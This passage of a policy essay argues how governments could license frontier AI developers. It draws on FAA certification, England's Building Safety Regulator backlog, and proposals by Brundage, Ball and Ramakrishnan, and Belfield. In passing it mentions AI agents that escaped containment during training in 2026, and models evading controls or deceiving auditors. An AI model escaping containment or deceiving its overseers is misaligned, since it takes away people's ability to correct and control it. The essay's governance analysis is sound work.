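A regulator can save much of the review time by assessing some things only once per developer, including how the company protects model weights, contains models during training, monitors its agents, reports incidents and decides whether to stop a run. But each new model needs fresh evidence of what it can do, whether it tries to evade its controls, and whether the safeguards work on it. The FAA similarly issues one certificate for a factory and another for each design.

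Suppose a full review takes 100 weeks of staff time, 70 of them on matters common to all the developer's models, and the developer releases six models a year. Reviewing everything each time would take 600 staff-weeks. Reviewing the common matters once would take

70 + (6 × 30) = 250.

The saving depends on the common part staying valid. A sandbox that contained last year's model may not contain one that is better at hacking, so its approval should state the highest level of ability it covers. Brundage and colleagues recommend occasional deep reviews of slow-changing matters such as safety culture, extra reviews after a release or serious incident, and automatic monitoring of settings that change daily.

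### England's high-rise buildings

England recently extended safety cases and approval to the building industry, which was not used to them. After a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017, Parliament created a Building Safety Regulator for tall residential buildings. The people responsible for an occupied tower must give the regulator a safety case report on fire and structural risks. Developers of new towers must pass three checks, called gateways. At Gateway 2 the regulator must approve the detailed design before construction starts, and at Gateway 3 it must approve the finished building before anyone moves in.

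The regulator has 12 weeks to decide on a new building at Gateway 2. In August 2025 the median approval took 43 weeks, and the regulator approved only 39% of applications (Housing Today, 2026). By the summer of 2026 the median had fallen to 22 weeks and the approval rate had risen to 91%. Gateway 3 has an eight-week limit, but of 158 applications in 2025, 55 took more than three months and one took 550 days. As a result, 5,594 finished homes stood empty (Tuahene, *Thousands of new homes left unoccupied due to building safety approval backlog*, 2026). From August to October 2026 the median Gateway 3 approval still took 21 weeks (Building Safety Regulator, *Building control approval application data*, 2026).

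Some of the delay left residents exposed to known hazards for longer. Work on the outside of existing towers, such as replacing dangerous cladding, took a median of 35 weeks to approve between April and June 2026 (Building Safety Regulator, 2026).

The regulator and applicants both caused the delays. Inside Housing's *BSR approves more than 11,000 new homes but misses forecasts* (2025) lists complex cases, missing information from applicants and a shortage of specialists as causes. Developers complained that nobody had told them how to show that a building was safe. Many applications were not ready. Between May and August 2026, 300 applications, 47% of those received, were invalid or withdrawn (FIS, 2026). Most of these were for work inside existing buildings.

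The regulator had also been assembling a separate team of specialists for each application. It moved applications for new buildings to a permanent central unit, which cut the time to set up a team from months to days (Inside Housing, *Building Safety Regulator approves seven in 10 Gateway 3 applications*, 2026). An AI regulator should probably start with such a unit.

The rise in approvals is harder to interpret. Applicants may have learned what the regulator wants, which would be a success. But the regulator has also kept working towards approval with applicants who had not supplied enough evidence after 12 weeks, according to Inside Housing's *Building Safety Regulator cuts Gateway 2 legacy backlog to three cases* (2026). This could be sensible help, or it could make officials reluctant to reject a design they had helped to improve, and the approval rate doesn't show which.

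The delays are evidence about approval by an understaffed agency more than about safety cases, which apply once people live in the building. They also show why the rule for missed deadlines matters. An English developer has to keep waiting when the regulator is late, but the American AI Security Act would let an AI developer release its model. The median approval took 22 weeks against a limit of 12, so under the Act's rule more than half of the new towers approved in those months could have gone ahead before the regulator had decided.

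### Who assesses, and who pays

Governments could hire the assessors themselves, license private firms, or have developers inspect one another. American nuclear companies chose peer review after Three Mile Island, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), an opinion article by a member of the institute's advisory board, says peer review worked because the industry supplied the best experts. The writer doubts that AI companies would lend key employees to inspect rivals, and proposes that a new body hire engineers instead.

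The article also says that self-regulation works when companies fear that the government will step in, and that this threat is now weak in AI. Peer reviewers in the nuclear industry could rely on the NRC's power to close a plant. A similar peer-review body for AI would be a good way to share lessons about escaped agents, but a poor substitute for a regulator.

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors, partly because governments may lack the expertise and speed. They would require auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and the industry, and work on standard terms so that companies can't shop for a friendly firm. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, so they have some interest in the market they propose. They define four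 levels of assurance:

| Level | Length and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost | When feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks or a few months; versions of one system and limited documents | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests | Gaps between written policy and practice | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
| 2 | Months; internal records and interviews across the company | Careless practice and selective reporting of results | Hidden training runs and skilled fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
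| 3 | Years; all models, records and relevant staff | Most concealment | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous; hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are rough guesses, and the last two dates assumed that large investments would be made soon. OpenAI's embedded assessments seem to last about as long as level 2 requires, but they don't meet its requirements for access because of the limits on talking to employees.

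Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. This is a reasonable start, but level 2 would be a weak basis for legal approval because the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving it. Volkswagen and two of Boeing's pilots did actively deceive their regulators. A regulator that relies on level 2 therefore needs its own right to make surprise checks.

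At level 3, somebody other than the developer has to pay. If level 3 cost $5 million a year for each of ten developers, the total would be $50 million, five times the American institute's budget. But each developer's $5 million is only 0.5% of the cost of a $1 billion model. A levy on developers could pay for the audits, with the regulator choosing the auditors. Government staff would still have to run the secret weapons tests and decide whether to approve each model.

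### The company or the model

A law also has to define whom it covers. Most laws do this by training compute. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) consider this a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini was small but beat many larger models at mathematics and programming, and its training almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Such models also improve when they have more time to reason about a question, which uses computation that is not part of training.

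Even counting the operations is difficult. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier point, and it is unclear which of those operations should count. If a covered model discovers a design that needs less computation, it is also unclear whether the law should cover a later model built on that design. Two states could answer these questions differently and disagree about whether the same model is covered.

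Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead cover companies that spend more than a set amount each year on AI research or computation. They think this would include five to ten American firms. Brundage and colleagues also prefer to assess whole companies, because an auditor can approve a low-risk public product and miss a riskier model inside the same firm. The Hugging Face breach supports their argument, since the models responsible were unreleased.

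A spending rule misses a small firm with a cheap but dangerous model, or a thief with a stolen one, and companies might avoid it by spreading their spending across partners. It would be best to use spending to decide whose security and management must be approved, and to keep a model-based duty for anyone whose system reaches a high hazard level. Ball and Ramakrishnan's position allows this, since they want to de-emphasize model-based rules without abolishing them.

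### Before training or before release

Approval before release comes when the most evidence about the model is available, but that is too late to prevent agents from escaping during training and testing, as they did in 2026. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect dangerous properties to emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes eventually requiring approval at both points. Before a large training run, a developer would submit a safety case covering the abilities it expects the model to have, its security and its testing plans. Belfield compares this with the permission scientists need for some high-risk biological experiments. Companies that refused to comply would lose the right to accumulate the advanced chips they need for training.

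Before training, a developer can show that its containment would hold a model somewhat more capable than it expects, that thieves could not easily copy the weights, and that somebody would notice an escape and stop the run. Nobody can prove at that stage that the model will be harmless, because it does not exist yet. The safety case before release can then concentrate on what the finished model does. A third approval, before wide use inside the company, would also make sense, because employees may give a model access to important systems months before customers can use it.

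Belfield's plan assumes that progress will keep depending on huge training runs, which each company attempts only once or twice a year. He accepts that the plan would make much less sense if that changed. Frequent updates and better small models have already weakened the assumption, so approval should cover a programme of training within stated limits, and developers should have to apply again before exceeding them.

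### From disclosure to approval

Governments could build this regime in stages, and move on when they are ready and not on a fixed date:

1. Developers notify the government of large training runs and report escapes and other near misses, even if nobody is hurt. The regulator hires specialists and publishes a first hazard scale.
2. Auditors with real access check whether developers' reports and practices match. A regulator that keeps finding unreported incidents should fix that before relying on developers' evidence.
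3. Developers submit safety cases, but the regulator can only comment on them. It gives some cases to two separate teams and plants errors in others, to learn whether reviewers agree and what they miss.
4. Developers above a set hazard level need approval before training and before release. This stage should begin only once the regulator has met its deadlines in trial reviews.

From the first stage, officials should have a narrow emergency power to stop a model. They can recognise a model that is breaking into other companies' computers long before they can judge a complete safety case.

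The main objection is that early rules lock in bad methods. Dean Ball wrote in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (Hyperdimensional, February 2026) that he opposed safety standards for frontier models at that point because he doubted that policymakers could design them well. His doubt has some historical support. American reactor rules focused on large pipe breaks until a stuck valve led to the meltdown at Three Mile Island. Companies that have paid to comply with a bad standard, and auditors who earn money from checking compliance, also defend it.

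But the government intervened even without a standard. By June, Ball's *What Should Be Done*, in Hyperdimensional, was describing a de facto licensing system in which nobody knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved. Rules officials invent during a crisis are likely to be worse than rules they have tested.

Putting only the duties in the statute, such as reporting escapes and persuading a reviewer, would reduce the risk of locking in bad methods. The regulator can put the tests and the hazard scale in guidance that lapses after a year or two unless renewed. This would give developers less certainty. A captured regulator could also quietly weaken the guidance, so the regulator should have to publish its reasons for each change. The third stage would also give the regulator evidence about which methods work before any company's release depended on them.
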